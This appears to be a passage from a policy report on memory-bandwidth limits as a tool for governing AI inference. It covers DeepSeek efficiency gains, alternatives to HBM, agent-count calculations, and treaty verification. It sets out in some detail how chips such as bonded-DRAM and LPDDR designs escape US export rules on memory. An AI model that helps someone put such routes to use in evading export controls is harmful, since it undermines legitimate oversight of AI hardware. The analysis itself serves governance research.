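| 2023 starting point | 143 | 3.1 |
| 4-bit weights | 38 | 2.8 |
| Cache of 890 bytes per token | 35 | 0.34 |
| Mixture of experts, 16 of 552 billion weights used | 8 | 0.08 |
| Speculative decoding | 5 | 0.08 |

One unit of bandwidth therefore gives about 29 times as much output as in 2023 for a single user, and about 40 times as much for many users. The 2026 model is also far more capable, which the table doesn't measure.

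For a single user, the savings from quantization and mixture of experts multiply almost perfectly, because nearly all the bytes read are weights. Shrinking the cache therefore hardly matters. The last row assumes that the model accepts four tokens per pass but reads 2.5 times as many bytes to check them, which reduces a possible fourfold saving to 1.6-fold.

With many users, 4-bit weights alone save little because the chips mostly read the cache. The small cache helps so much because it makes room for the large batches that make the mixture of experts worthwhile. With only 64 users, the chips would read most of the 552 billion weights to write 64 tokens, which is more per token than in 2023. The table assumes about 3,900 users. Speculation adds nothing at that batch size because it requires idle arithmetic circuits, and the large batch already uses them. Set block decoding relies on the same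 idle circuits, so its savings would overlap with those of speculation. XQuant's savings would overlap with those of DeepSeek's cache designs, which have already removed most of what XQuant would compress.

At 3,900 users, the eight H200s reach their arithmetic limit. With a larger batch, halving their bandwidth would not reduce total output, though each user would wait longer. The 70-billion-weight model, by contrast, stays memory-bound at this context length however many users it has. These are theoretical limits, and real systems would fall well short of them because the chips also have to exchange data.

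The savings are larger with long texts. At 131,072 tokens per sequence, the same calculation gives 49 GB per token for the 2023 model, if it could have accepted a text that long, and 0.15 GB for the new one, which is about 300 times less.

### Memory on the processor

Some companies avoid DRAM by keeping the weights inside the processor, in a type of memory called SRAM. SRAM is extremely fast but takes up far more silicon per bit than DRAM. Groq's first chip has 230 MB of SRAM with 80 TB/s of bandwidth. Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer, and its WSE-3 has 44 GB with 21,000 TB/s.

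At 8 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V3 fits on five H200s but would need about 2,900 Groq chips or 16 Cerebras wafers. The 4-bit version of the 70-billion-weight model takes up 35 GB and fits on a single Cerebras wafer. On-chip memory is therefore a practical substitute for high-bandwidth memory when the model is small and its users will pay for speed, but it is expensive for the largest models.

The US rule on memory stacks doesn't cover the memory on Groq's chip, because the rule applies only to DRAM. The chip provides about 110 GB/s per square millimeter, far above the rule's threshold of 2. The January 2026 ceiling on finished chips also counts only DRAM bandwidth, which for this chip is zero. The export controls restrict these processors by their arithmetic speed. Groq's has a TPP of 6,000, enough to fall under the strictest heading.

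### Graphics and phone memory

Cheaper DRAM offers plenty of capacity but less bandwidth. The RTX 5090D V2, the gaming card NVIDIA made for China, has 24 GB of GDDR7 and 1.3 TB/s of bandwidth, so 28 cards could store DeepSeek-V3. Together they would have more bandwidth than five H200s, but the slow connections between the cards would leave much of it unused.

LPDDR, the memory used in phones, is a more serious alternative for data centers. Huawei has announced the Ascend 950PR with 128 GB of memory and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, and the chip probably uses something like LPDDR. Six of these chips could hold DeepSeek-V3, compared with five H200s, but each has a third of an H200's bandwidth.

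Like GDDR7, LPDDR is far below the density threshold. A package with 64 wires at 9.6 Gb/s delivers 77 GB/s, and would have to fit into 38 square millimeters to reach 2 GB/s per square millimeter. Lowering the threshold enough to include both types would also cover the memory in ordinary phones and graphics cards.

An operator could also use a lot of LPDDR at once. In FengHuang, a Microsoft design described by Li and colleagues, several processors share a large pool of LPDDR6 through a bridge chip. Each processor keeps only a little fast memory and fetches each block of weights just before using it. In simulations, this cut the memory beside each processor by up to 93 percent, and four GPUs performed about as well as a standard server with eight H200s. Nobody has built the system, which depends on a new bridge chip with very fast links. It would get around a limit on HBM capacity, but not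 a limit on a chip's total DRAM bandwidth if the regulator counted the links to the pool.

### DRAM bonded to the processor

The most direct replacement for HBM is DRAM mounted on the processor. Manufacturers can join the two with hybrid bonding, which presses copper contacts together without solder, allowing many more connections in the same area. In July 2026 the Chinese company DFSX presented the DF1000, an accelerator of this kind. Mujtaba (2026) reports in *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* that it has 6.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, performs 520 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and is made on an old 14-nanometer process with an entirely Chinese supply chain.

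If the chip achieves those figures in use, it has a third more bandwidth than an H200 and about half its arithmetic speed, which is a good balance for decode. But the figures come from the company's own presentation. Mujtaba also gives no capacity, so we can't tell how many chips a large model would need. Capacity could well be the weak point, because the memory has to fit over the processor instead of around it.

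CXMT, whose HBM output remains small, may be shifting toward such custom designs. Sohail (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions*, relays a Korean report of this shift, which also says that Chinese firms have made several sample chips. Sohail adds that nobody yet knows whether the chips can match HBM in AI inference, what they will cost, or what share will work in volume production.

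The density threshold would not stop any of this, because the rule excludes memory already packaged with a processor, and a chip made and used in China is never exported. The memory is certainly dense enough to exceed the threshold of 2 GB/s per square millimeter. To stay below it, memory with 6.4 TB/s would have to cover 3,200 square millimeters, several times the size of a large processor. Only controls on manufacturing equipment could slow production of such chips, and according to Epoch AI, those controls do not cover the bonding machines used for HBM.

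### Arithmetic inside the memory

Another approach is to do the arithmetic in the memory, where the data is already stored. A DRAM chip can read much more data internally than it can send out through its pins. However, adding arithmetic circuits directly to a DRAM chip reduces its memory density, because DRAM factories make poor logic circuits. Kiyawat and colleagues put the loss at 25 to 75 percent in earlier designs.

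The Sangam design puts the arithmetic on separate small chips next to the DRAM, with up to 400 GB/s of internal bandwidth per memory chip. In its designers' simulations, it generated 6 to 10 times as many tokens per second as an H100, depending on the model, but the H100 remained better at large multiplications in prefill. There is no product to count or measure. A bandwidth density rule based on the data leaving the package would not cover such a design, but a rule that counted the internal 400 GB/s would cover any package smaller than 200 square millimeters.

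### Many weaker chips joined together

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips so that they can work almost as one machine. Each chip has 128 GB of memory and 3.2 TB/s of bandwidth, which gives the system 49 TB and about 1,230 TB/s, the same bandwidth as 256 H200s. Six chips could store DeepSeek-V3, but Huawei spreads the model over hundreds, with as little as one expert on each of a chip's two dies, so that each chip reads only a small part of the model per step.

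Zuo and colleagues measured 1,943 tokens a second per chip when generating text with DeepSeek-R1, with less than 50 ms between tokens. Relative to arithmetic speed, that was higher than published results for the H100 and for DeepSeek's own H800s. When they required less than 15 ms between tokens, output fell to 538 tokens a second per chip.

CloudMatrix shows that good links can make up for weak processors, but it does not show that a buyer can do without HBM, because each system contains 3,072 stacks, all above the density threshold. A limit on stacks therefore restricts CloudMatrix at least as much as it restricts a system of better chips. If Huawei linked chips that use LPDDR in the same way, it would need no HBM, but it would need twice as many chips to reach the same bandwidth.

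### Separate chips for prefill and decode

Since prefill needs little memory bandwidth, an operator short of HBM can save the HBM it has for decode. Huawei now sells two chips for this, the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT, which has HBM, for decode. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes how Huawei's cloud service already divided the work between older chips. It ran prefill on both the Ascend 910B and the 910C, but decode only on the 910Cs in CloudMatrix, and sent the cache between them over an ordinary data-center network.

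Moving prefill to chips without HBM saves more HBM when prompts are long relative to answers. On CloudMatrix, each chip can process 6,688 prompt tokens a second. A request with a 4,096-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer takes 0.61 seconds of chip time for prefill and 0.51 for decode, so moving prefill would free more than half of the HBM chips' time. For a reasoning model that writes 8,000 tokens in response to a 200-token question, it would free less than 1 percent.

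The table below compares the main products. The last column shows whether the US density rule applies to exports of the memory by itself.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Capacity (GB) | Chips to store DeepSeek-V3 | Density rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | HBM3E | 4.8 | 141 | 5 | Yes |
| Ascend 910C | HBM2E | 3.2 | 128 | 6 | Yes |
| Groq, first chip | On the processor | 80 | 0.23 | about 2,900 | No |
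| Cerebras WSE-3 | On the processor | 21,000 | 44 | 16 | No |
| RTX 5090D V2 | GDDR7 | 1.3 | 24 | 28 | No |
| Ascend 950PR | Probably LPDDR | 1.6 | 128 | 6 | No |
| DF1000 | Bonded DRAM | 6.4 | Unknown | Unknown | Not once bonded |

### How often a memory limit would need revising

A 40-fold gain in about three years is a factor of 3.4 a year, or a doubling roughly every seven months. The single-user figure gives nearly the same pace. A government using a bandwidth limit to hold a country's AI output constant from 2023 would have had to halve the limit about every seven months.

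The same methods can't deliver this again, because weights have already gone from 16 bits to 4 and can't go much lower without losing accuracy, and the newest caches are already too small to matter at moderate context lengths. Further gains will have to come mostly from models that use fewer weights, or from ideas nobody has published yet. A yearly review therefore seems a reasonable minimum, with an extra one if bonded DRAM reaches volume production. The density threshold could stay the same for longer, because GDDR7 and LPDDR are so far below it.

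Better algorithms also undermine caps on training compute, and DeepSeek's last two generations allow a rough comparison of the effects on compute and memory. The company reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash is comparable to that of V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding. By the rule of six operations per weight and token, pretraining V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold of 10^25. Pretraining V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens took 4.3 × 10^24. Training compute for similar ability thus fell by a factor of 2.2, while the weights used per token and the cache fell by factors of 3.1 and nearly 6.

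This comparison covers only one pair of models and was made by their own developer, so it can't establish a long-run rate. It does suggest that memory limits weaken at least as fast as training caps, and perhaps faster.

Limits on memory are also harder to revise than limits on training. A government can lower a training threshold before the next model is trained, but lowering a bandwidth ceiling doesn't affect chips already in data centers. An H20 sold in 2024 generates more tokens each time its owner installs a more efficient model, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which anyone can download.

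## Testing whether a memory limit reaches risks that training-compute caps miss

A cap on the FLOP used to train a model doesn't affect how many chips run the model later, how long it reasons, or how many copies of it work at once. A cap on the combined arithmetic speed of a company's or country's chips affects all three, because it counts the chips that run models, but it undercounts chips like the H20, which have a lot of memory bandwidth for their TPP. The complaint that compute limits ignore inference therefore applies mainly to training caps, and a memory limit adds much more to a training cap than to a cap on combined arithmetic speed.

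Governments have used both kinds of limit. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a training threshold of 10^26 operations and also required reports on computing clusters above a certain speed, which can run models as well as train them. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. BIS now allows 12 million points of TPP for remote customers from China, which is also a limit of the second kind.

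A cap on training compute does not cover inference, which accounts for most of the operations. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of training to inference compute of about 1 to 4, which makes training about a fifth of the total, and expects inference's share to grow.

### The debate over training thresholds

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argued that training-compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the link between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Developers can improve a finished model with little or no extra training FLOP by letting it reason step by step, by having it write many answers and pick the best, or by giving it tools and a search engine. Hooker also objected that nobody had justified 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over any other number, and that the rules count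 FLOP per model although many products chain several models together. Each model could be under the threshold while the system performs like a model above it.

Heim and Koessler replied that this criticism rests on a misunderstanding of what the thresholds are for. They accept that training compute is a very crude proxy for risk, since it loosely predicts a model's error rate, which loosely predicts its abilities, which loosely predict its risks. But a regulator needs a cheap way to decide which few models should undergo expensive tests. Training compute is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. They would use it only as a first filter, and base the safety measures a developer must take on the test results.

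Both sides cite the same estimate that improvements after pretraining can raise a model's abilities by a factor of 5 to 20, which Heim and Koessler express as an equivalent increase in training compute. Hooker concludes that a fixed threshold will miss dangerous models, while Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should allow for these gains when they set the threshold and should test the improved model. Their approach works if the gain is about the same for every model, but inference scaling lets the user choose how large it is.

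Ord (2025) develops this argument furthest, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. He cites an estimate that ten times as much inference on a task improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining. He suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference. By that estimate, the extra inference is equivalent to 81 to 10,000 times the training compute, so the model would perform like one trained with 8 × 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP. Even the low end is above the European threshold, though not the Californian one.

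Ord cautions that gains from inference often level off after a few factors of ten, and that they are largest for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Models with a lot of training also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with the most training. He therefore doesn't recommend scrapping the thresholds. His suggestions include adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to reason at length, and relying more on tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget.

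Ord wrote when pretraining seemed to be bringing smaller gains, and he considered a future in which pretraining compute stopped growing. It has kept growing since then, if the estimate of about 10^27 operations for Anthropic's Mythos is close. Inference now adds to the capability gained from pretraining rather than replacing it, so the first filter is more useful than Ord's scenario implies.

A fixed training-compute threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. A regulator could have too many models to examine and still miss a smaller model with a large inference budget.

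Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that none of the American, European and British compute thresholds covers inference, and calls the thresholds necessary but not sufficient. Ansari also summarizes, from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), four ways to avoid a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using more compute for inference. A memory limit directly affects only the last of these.

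A memory limit also can't replace a training threshold as the first filter for finding models to examine. It restricts how much work any model can do, but a data center's bandwidth doesn't show which model needs testing. A harmless model needs as much bandwidth as a dangerous one of the same design.

### How many agents a given bandwidth supports

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Suppose an operator has 1,000 H200s with a combined bandwidth of 4,800 TB/s, in servers of eight. Each server shares one copy of the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples, with 8-bit weights and a 16-bit cache. Each agent has 32,768 tokens of context, which take up 10.7 GB, and writes 50 tokens a second. The number of agents per server is:

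agents = (bandwidth ÷ tokens per second − size of the weights) ÷ size of one agent's cache

- At 50 tokens a second, each step lasts 20 ms, and the eight chips can read 768 GB in that time.
- The weights take up 70 GB of this, which leaves 698 GB for caches.
- That is enough for 65 agents per server, or about 8,100 on all 125 servers.

The servers have enough memory for 98 agents each, so bandwidth is the limit here. If a rule halved the bandwidth, each server could read only 384 GB per step, and the number of agents would fall to 29 per server, or about 3,600 in total. The number falls by more than half because each server must still read the same amount of weight data at every step. The operator could instead keep all 8,100 agents and let each write 25 tokens a second. Halving the chips' arithmetic speed would change neither the number of agents nor their writing speed, since writing uses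 only 5 percent of the chips' arithmetic capacity.

Agents also read files, web pages and program output, and reading takes mostly arithmetic. In this example, each agent has enough spare arithmetic to read about 20 new tokens for every token it writes. Agents that read more than that would reach the arithmetic limit first.

These are theoretical maximums. Real systems mostly reach 20 to 50 percent of theoretical performance, which would give the operator between 1,600 and 4,100 agents.

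The same calculation can test which unit better predicts the number of agents. The table compares a cap of 15.8 million TPP points with a cap of 4,800 TB/s of bandwidth, each just high enough to allow the 1,000 H200s.

| Chip | Agents under the TPP cap | Agents under the bandwidth cap |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5,400 | 7,700 |
| H200 | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| B200 | 6,100 | 8,400 |
| Rubin | 2,900 | 6,500 |
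| H20 | 44,300 | 8,000 |

Under the bandwidth cap, the number of agents hardly depends on which chip the operator buys. Under the TPP cap, it varies by a factor of almost three among the four mainstream chips, and the H20 allows more than five times as many agents as the H200. (Agents on H20s could read only about three new tokens for each one they write, so they would suit some jobs poorly.)

But this result depends on the model. If the operator switches to one the size of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 4-bit weights, each agent's cache shrinks from 10.7 GB to 0.03 GB. The 1,000 H200s could then run about 1.2 million agents in theory, limited by their arithmetic speed. Halving the bandwidth would still reduce the number of agents on eight-chip servers, because reading the weights takes up most of each step. An operator who spread the model over 32 chips would lose no agents, as long as the links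 between the chips were fast enough. For models like this one, a cap on total FLOP/s would restrict the number of agents at least as well as a memory limit.

The number of agents matters because it determines how much a new model can do soon after its release. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. Ord argues that inference scaling reduces this number. If a model needs 100 times as much inference for the same quality of work, the same chips can do only 1 percent as many tasks. A memory limit lowers the number further, especially for a model that relies on long reasoning.

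### Longer reasoning for each answer

A memory limit makes long reasoning slower or more expensive, but it affects a service with millions of users far more than it affects someone with one important question.

With Ord's factor of 10,000, a model would write 10 million tokens for an answer that normally takes 1,000, perhaps as thousands of separate attempts from which a program picks the best. One of the eight-chip servers above, running 65 attempts at a time, would finish in 51 minutes, or in 103 minutes with half the bandwidth. A government therefore can't prevent a single dangerous answer, such as a design for a chemical weapon, by halving bandwidth.

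Giving every user the same treatment would be much harder, because the 125 servers could answer only about 3,500 such questions a day, compared with 35 million at the ordinary length. A memory limit therefore determines how widely an operator can offer long reasoning, and who gets it if there isn't enough. Ord notes that OpenAI already charged ten times as much for access to the model versions that use the most inference.

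### AI research inside a laboratory

AI companies increasingly use agents in their own research, which could speed up development of the next models. A training cap doesn't cover this work. Ord adds that the European threshold requires oversight only once a company puts a model on the EU market, so a company could use a much better model internally without any outsider knowing. Ansari cites a different reading, in which the EU AI Act covers internal use with narrow exceptions, but finds that nobody has worked out what this means for inference.

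According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, or about one agent running around the clock for each researcher. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The company's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, put the median at $2,400. Some researchers use up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Emberson fitted the growth rate given in the title of *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

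List prices also set a rough upper limit on the hardware involved. Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024 that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they called optimistic. At that price, $2,400 rents 56 H100s for a day. The true number is probably much lower, because list prices include the AI company's other costs and profit. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers at the median would need at most 56,000 H100s for its agents. Epoch AI's estimates imply that NVIDIA will sell the equivalent of more than 22 million H100s in 2026, measured by arithmetic speed, so the laboratory would need under 0.3 percent of that year's sales. Average use must be well above the median, since the heaviest users spend so much, but even five times the median would require only slightly over 1 percent.

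A leading company could therefore stay under a fairly tight limit and still supply all its researchers by cutting back elsewhere. There is evidence that companies shift chips between uses in this way. On August 7, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of its possible hacking ability. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement-learning work on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but increases for other models offset about 85 percent of the decline. OpenAI concluded that when new controls are introduced, compute will naturally move to other uses. A memory limit would reduce the total instead of restricting one use, but managers would still choose what to cut, and they are unlikely to start with research that improves their next model.

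This could change quickly if the use of agents keeps growing. If it doubled every month, the number of H100s required would rise from 56,000 to more than 22 million in about nine months. Nobody could buy chips that fast, so growth would have to slow, and a memory limit would then affect how many agents a laboratory can run.

Research also needs experiments, many of which are small training runs. A training cap misses these because each is far below the threshold, and a memory limit barely slows those that are pretraining runs. OpenAI describes compute as a "gating factor" that may become more important as agents remove other bottlenecks. A limit on total FLOP/s restricts the experiments and, less accurately, the agents, so it suits this risk better than a limit on memory alone.

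### Capability from reinforcement learning

A cap on training compute can still cover some reinforcement learning. A recital in the EU AI Act counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation toward a model's training compute, and Ord also includes inference done during training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later stages usually took about 1 percent as much compute, and 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. That reason no longer holds at the frontier. According to Ord, xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it developed Grok 4.

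Even a training-compute cap that counts every operation gives too little weight to writing practice answers. Writing a token takes a third as many operations as training on it, but in the earlier example writing took 51 to 73 percent of the chips' time. A memory limit acts directly on this writing step.

Ord describes how inference during training could add capability more quickly. A developer gives a model extra inference so that it produces better answers, trains a new model to give those answers without the extra inference, and repeats the process. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way by playing 29 million games against itself. It reached a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without searching ahead, it still reached 3,055.

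It is uncertain how far this method could improve language models. Ord noted in 2025 that no laboratory had shown it working for language models, and that it might level off early or work only in fields such as mathematics. If it does work, memory bandwidth would be a major constraint because the models would repeatedly write long answers. A training-compute cap would also apply once the total compute used across rounds reached the threshold.

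### Stolen and openly released weights

When someone steals a model or downloads an openly released one, the training has already happened. A cap on training can make the original developer protect the weights or test the model before release, but it doesn't limit the person who runs the copy, who still needs chips. Ord argues that if inference dominates the cost, stolen weights are worth less, because the thief avoids only the smaller cost of training. Open weights likewise become less useful to ordinary users and less worrying to governments. A memory limit strengthens this effect by making inference scarcer.

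A memory limit reaches risks that training-compute caps miss, but only those from large operations. A criminal group with one server of eight H200s can run a few dozen agents on DeepSeek-V3. Ord accepts that inference scaling could increase some kinds of misuse, because someone who needs only a few very good answers can get them from a weaker, more easily obtained model.

People who steal or download a model can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1 percent is about 10^23 operations, which 1,000 H100s could do in under three days at 40 percent of their peak speed. Neither a training threshold nor a memory limit would prevent this.

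Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, such as having cloud companies check their customers. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. However, fine-tuning defeats restrictions built into the model, and none of the twenty is adequate against a capable state that runs the model on its own chips. A memory limit has the advantage of applying to the hardware, so it works the same way whatever anyone does to the weights. But either it has to take effect before the state gets the chips, or the state has to agree to it.

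According to Ord, all hardware controls may weaken because operators can spread inference over many small data centers, while large training runs work best in one place. If operators spread inference out, export controls and monitoring of large sites would catch less of it. A limit enforced when chips leave the factory or the country would weaken less than one that depends on finding the data centers.

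### Small models on ordinary computers

A memory limit largely misses small models. On a public leaderboard that Hooker tracked, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion weights rose from 39 percent to 77 percent in about two years. Developers get some of this improvement by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* points out that the small model keeps much of the larger one's ability without needing a training run of the original size. Its own training can stay far below any threshold.

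An 8-billion-weight model with the shape of Llama 3.1 8B takes up 4 GB at 4 bits per weight, and its cache for 32,768 tokens takes up 4.3 GB. By the formula above, one RTX 5090D V2, the 24 GB gaming card for China, can run four agents of this model at more than 50 tokens a second each. About 2,000 of these cards could run as many agents as 1,000 H200s running the 70-billion-weight model. Agents running the smaller model would be less capable, but that may not matter for mass-produced spam or simple fraud.

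A ceiling low enough to prevent this would have to cover a large share of gaming cards, and eventually laptops. NVIDIA cut the RTX 5090D's bandwidth and capacity by a quarter for the V2, but that lowers the number of agents only from six to four. Training caps and limits on data-center FLOP/s also miss these models, so a regulator worried about them needs laws that apply to the harmful use itself.

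The following table matches the risks to the three kinds of limit.

| Risk | Cap on training FLOP | Cap on total chip FLOP/s | Limit on memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | Misses it | Limits how many people get it | Limits how many people get it |
| Many agents at once | Misses it | Limits it, but undercounts memory-rich chips | Limits it, unless the model is compute-bound |
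| AI research in a laboratory | Misses it | Limits agents and experiments | Limits agents |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts it, but gives generation too little weight | Slows it | Slows generation |
| Stolen or open weights | Misses their use | Limits large operations | Limits large operations |
| Small models on consumer hardware | Misses them | Misses them | Misses them |

### Objections to a memory limit

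A memory limit restrains ordinary services as much as dangerous ones. A chip reads its memory in the same way whether it is generating tokens for a chatbot that helps with homework or an agent that breaks into computers. The limit may even restrain harmless services more, because an operator short of bandwidth will drop the uses that bring in the least money, many of which are harmless.

Supporters can reply that a government can choose whom the limit applies to. An export control restricts another country's chips and leaves domestic services alone, and an agreement between countries could slow the growth in bandwidth without reducing what already exists. This is a good answer for those two cases, but it doesn't help a government that wants to reduce misuse at home, where most of the burden would fall on harmless users. Customer checks and monitoring by cloud companies are better suited to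 that goal, and Ansari's ratings suggest that they can work when the operator cooperates.

Critics can also say that the limit restricts how much AI someone can run, but not what one copy can do. The 51-minute calculation largely supports them. More inference makes a model more capable, but a single server provides enough for a few hard problems. Supporters can reply that some dangers depend on quantity, such as attacks on thousands of targets at once, or a research effort with more agents than any laboratory has staff. Governments that fear one very capable copy more than a million ordinary ones should focus on testing models and protecting weights.

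A third objection is that simpler units would be enough. A regulator could count chip-hours, meaning the number of chips times the hours they run, or cap total FLOP/s. Chip-hours are easy to understand, but an hour on a Rubin chip provides almost five times the bandwidth of an hour on an H20, so the regulator would have to weight each chip. Weighting by arithmetic speed leads back to total FLOP/s.

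The case for total FLOP/s is stronger. Total FLOP/s covers pretraining, experiments and inference with one number, and for mainstream chips it predicted the number of agents to within a factor of three. A bandwidth cap alone would also leave the opposite gap, because an operator could buy chips with a lot of arithmetic relative to their bandwidth. About 5,600 L40S cards have the same combined bandwidth as 1,000 H200s but twice the combined TPP.

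For a regulator who has only a training cap, adding a limit on total FLOP/s would close more of the gap than adding one on memory. But a FLOP/s limit fails when a buyer can choose or design chips for their memory, as with the 44,300 agents on H20s, and Chinese companies can do both. A memory limit is worth its extra complexity when the chips differ widely in their ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic and the models they run still spend most of their time waiting for memory.

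## Writing and verifying a memory limit in an international agreement

An international agreement that limits memory has to define a unit, decide which memory it covers, and give inspectors a way to check the total. The US government can interpret its own export controls as it likes, but governments that distrust each other need definitions that lead both sides' inspectors to the same number.

### Choosing the unit

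The table below compares the H200, the H20 and Huawei's Ascend 910C. It assumes stack areas of 121 square millimeters for the NVIDIA chips and 110 for the 910C. The last row divides bandwidth by 16-bit arithmetic speed, which for the 910C is 600 trillion FLOP/s by the figures in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

| Unit | H200 | H20 | Ascend 910C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
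| Stacks | 6 | 6 | 8 | 910C, then the other two |
| Capacity (GB) | 141 | 96 | 128 | H200, 910C, H20 |
| Bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 | H200, H20, 910C |
| Bandwidth density (GB/s per mm²) | 6.6 | 5.5 | 3.6 | H200, H20, 910C |
| Bytes per 1,000 operations | 4.8 | 27 | 5.3 | H20, 910C, H200 |

Each chip ranks first on at least one measure, so negotiators will argue about which unit to use. A cap equal to 1,000 H200s would allow 750 Ascend 910Cs if it counted memory stacks and 1,500 if it counted bandwidth. China would do better under a bandwidth cap as long as it relies on older memory.

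| Unit | What it restrains | How to game it | Ease of counting | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of stacks | Production of chips with HBM | Make faster or larger stacks, or use other memory | Easy: few factories make them | Badly: an HBM4 stack has over four times the bandwidth of an HBM2E stack |
| Total capacity | Model size and number of users | Keep data in slower memory elsewhere | Easy: software can't add any | Unevenly: chips gain capacity slowly, but new models need far less cache |
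| Total bandwidth | Tokens generated | Understate the memory's speed | Harder: requires ratings or tests | Badly: models need ever fewer bytes per token |
| Bandwidth per chip | Speed of the best chips | Use more, smaller chips | Easy: test a sample | Badly: each chip generation outgrows it |
| Bandwidth density | Type of memory | Spread slower memory over a larger area | Easy: two numbers from product documents | Slowly, unless bonded DRAM becomes common |
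| Bandwidth relative to FLOP/s | Memory-rich chips such as the H20 | Add cheap arithmetic circuits | Harder: depends on the number length | Unpredictably: 8-bit speed is rising faster than 16-bit |

Total bandwidth is the best unit for the limit because it comes closest to determining how many tokens a country's chips can generate, but an inspector can't see it. An HBM4 stack delivers about 2 TB/s at the JEDEC speed, and 3 TB/s at the 11.7 Gb/s per wire that Samsung's version reaches, according to a Korean report by 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. The agreement would have to count every stack at the fastest speed its maker supports, whatever speed the buyer declares.

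Stacks of high-bandwidth memory are easier to count because inspectors can number them. If each serial number is linked to a bandwidth rating, inspectors can add up the ratings to get the total bandwidth.

A cap on bandwidth per chip, or on bandwidth relative to FLOP/s, doesn't limit total bandwidth, because a country could buy any number of compliant chips. A cap on density doesn't limit the total either, but density is useful for defining which memory counts, as in the US rule on stacks.

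### What published proposals count

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, has published a full draft treaty that counts memory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Every "covered chip cluster" would have to be in a facility open to inspectors. Article II defines such a cluster as one with "aggregate effective computing capacity or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents", which for memory means more than 1,280 GB.

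*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also from MIRI, makes the case for the memory condition. If the threshold counted only arithmetic, a developer could split a training run across many small sites, each with 50 A100s and 4,000 GB of memory, without registering any of them. In the paper's simulations, the memory condition reduces the largest model that fits at one site from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. The developer would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and a 10^25 FLOP model would cost roughly 50 percent more. That would deter some developers, but a government could easily afford it.

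The condition would restrict inference much more, although neither paper argues for it on those grounds. With a threshold based only on arithmetic, an owner could keep 106 H20s unregistered, with a combined bandwidth of 424 TB/s. The memory condition would lower the maximum to 13 H20s with 52 TB/s, about the bandwidth of 16 H100s.

The draft defines an H100-equivalent by arithmetic speed alone, so a final text should state the figure of 1,280 GB in the condition itself. "Accelerator memory" also needs a definition, because it could include GDDR and LPDDR, while the simulation paper recommends counting HBM. Eleven Ascend 950PRs, with 1,408 GB of memory that is probably LPDDR, would exceed the limit if it covered all accelerator memory, but not if it covered only HBM.

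Article VII would also let the treaty's technical body restrict the "memory bandwidth at which chips can operate", partly to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. The earlier calculations suggest that this would backfire, because it would slow permitted inference far more than pretraining. A limit on arithmetic speed would suit the draft's purpose better. Scher and colleagues write in their notes that high-bandwidth memory and other chip metrics "matter less than the number of operations per second", which is largely right for a treaty about pretraining.

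*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), whose contributors include RAND researchers, defines an AI accelerator as "a circuit board containing an AI chip, along with memory and other components". This definition includes memory as a component, but not as a quantity to limit. The paper's definition of an AI chip, one that "efficiently executes computational operations" for AI, doesn't mention memory.

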